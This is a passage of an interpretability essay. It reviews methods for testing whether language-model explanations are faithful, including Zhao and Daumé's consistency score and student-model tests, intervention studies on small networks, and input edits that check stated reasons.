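In *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, Zhao and Daumé (2025) asked whether an explanation supports the model's answer over the opposite answer. They used models that judge whether hotel and product reviews are genuine or fake. In one example, GPT-4 cites a review's positive language as a reason to call it genuine and also as a reason to call it fake.

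Their measure compares the model's confidence with and without the explanation in its input:

consistency = log(odds of the answer with the explanation) − log(odds without it)

If the explanation raises the probability of "genuine" from 0.8 to 0.9, the odds rise from 4 to 9 and the score is 0.81. A score below zero means the explanation made the model less confident in its own answer. Between 62% and 86% of explanations from three models scored below zero.

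That figure may exaggerate the problem. Zhao and Daumé trained the models to classify reviews without explanations, so any added text might have made them less certain. An explanation that lowers an answer's probability from 0.99 to 0.95 scores −1.65, although the probability is still high. Adding irrelevant text of the same length would show how much of the fall comes from the unfamiliar format.

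They then trained the models to write more consistent explanations. For each review, a model wrote 80 explanations of its answer, and they trained it to prefer the highest-scoring explanations to the lowest-scoring. Average consistency rose for all three models but stayed below zero for one.

To test whether the explanations had also become more faithful, Zhao and Daumé trained a second model, the student, on 10 or 20 examples of the first model's answers and explanations. The student then predicted the first model's answers to new reviews without seeing explanations. The table shows its F1 scores out of 100.

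| Reviews | Model explained | Answers only | Ordinary explanations | Explanations trained for consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | Mistral | 55.5 | 66.2 | 69.8 |
| Hotels | Llama 2 | 59.6 | 58.3 | 63.4 |
| Hotels | Yi-1.5 | 63.0 | 66.0 | 70.9 |
| Products | Mistral | 83.2 | 85.2 | 86.7 |
| Products | Llama 2 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
| Products | Yi-1.5 | 67.8 | 75.5 | 85.2 |

The new explanations probably contained more useful information. An explanation could score well on consistency merely by repeating the verdict, but repetition is unlikely to account for these gains because the student already had the verdicts.

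However, the information may be about reviews in general rather than the model's reasons. The explained models had F1 scores of about 93 to 94 on held-out reviews, so anything that helps the student recognise fake reviews would also help it predict their answers, whether or not the models used the same clues. A better test would use the reviews that the first model got wrong, because explanations that reflect its reasons should help the student predict its mistakes. Without that test, the results show that the explanations match the answers better and teach the student more, but not whether they are faithful. Training feature attributions to agree has the same limitation.

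### What direct intervention can settle

A pattern can appear in every network without contributing to its performance. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, information about the two separate inputs accounted for about 77% of the variation in the main group of neurons, and information about their combination accounted for 11%. Removing the first kind did not increase the network's error, whereas removing the second made the network worse than random guessing. A comparison across seeds could have shown that both patterns recur, but only the intervention showed which one the network's performance depended on. This result holds whether the matrix account or the coset account is right.

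Interventions are less decisive about how a network uses a part. Stander and colleagues used the coset account to predict the effects of several changes. For example, reversing the sign of the signals from both inputs should not matter, but reversing only one should ruin the result. Accuracy stayed at 100% in the first case and fell to 0% in the second. But Wu and colleagues got similar results when they made the same changes to a network for which the coset account could not be true. By Schupbach's standard, these interventions added little support for the coset account, because a rival account would have led to the same predictions. If the predictions had failed, that would have counted heavily against the coset account.

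Duplicate hidden units, like duplicate features, need a combined test: switching off either one changes nothing, but switching off both makes the network fail.

Researchers can test written explanations by changing the input. If adding "I think the answer is A" changes a model's answer to A, the suggestion influenced the model, even if every explanation it writes gives a different reason. If a model's explanation for labeling a hotel review fake is that the review lacks detail, researchers can add detail and see whether the label changes. The added sentences may also change the review's tone or length, so a changed label would support the explanation only if edits that changed tone and length in the same way, without adding detail, left the label unchanged.
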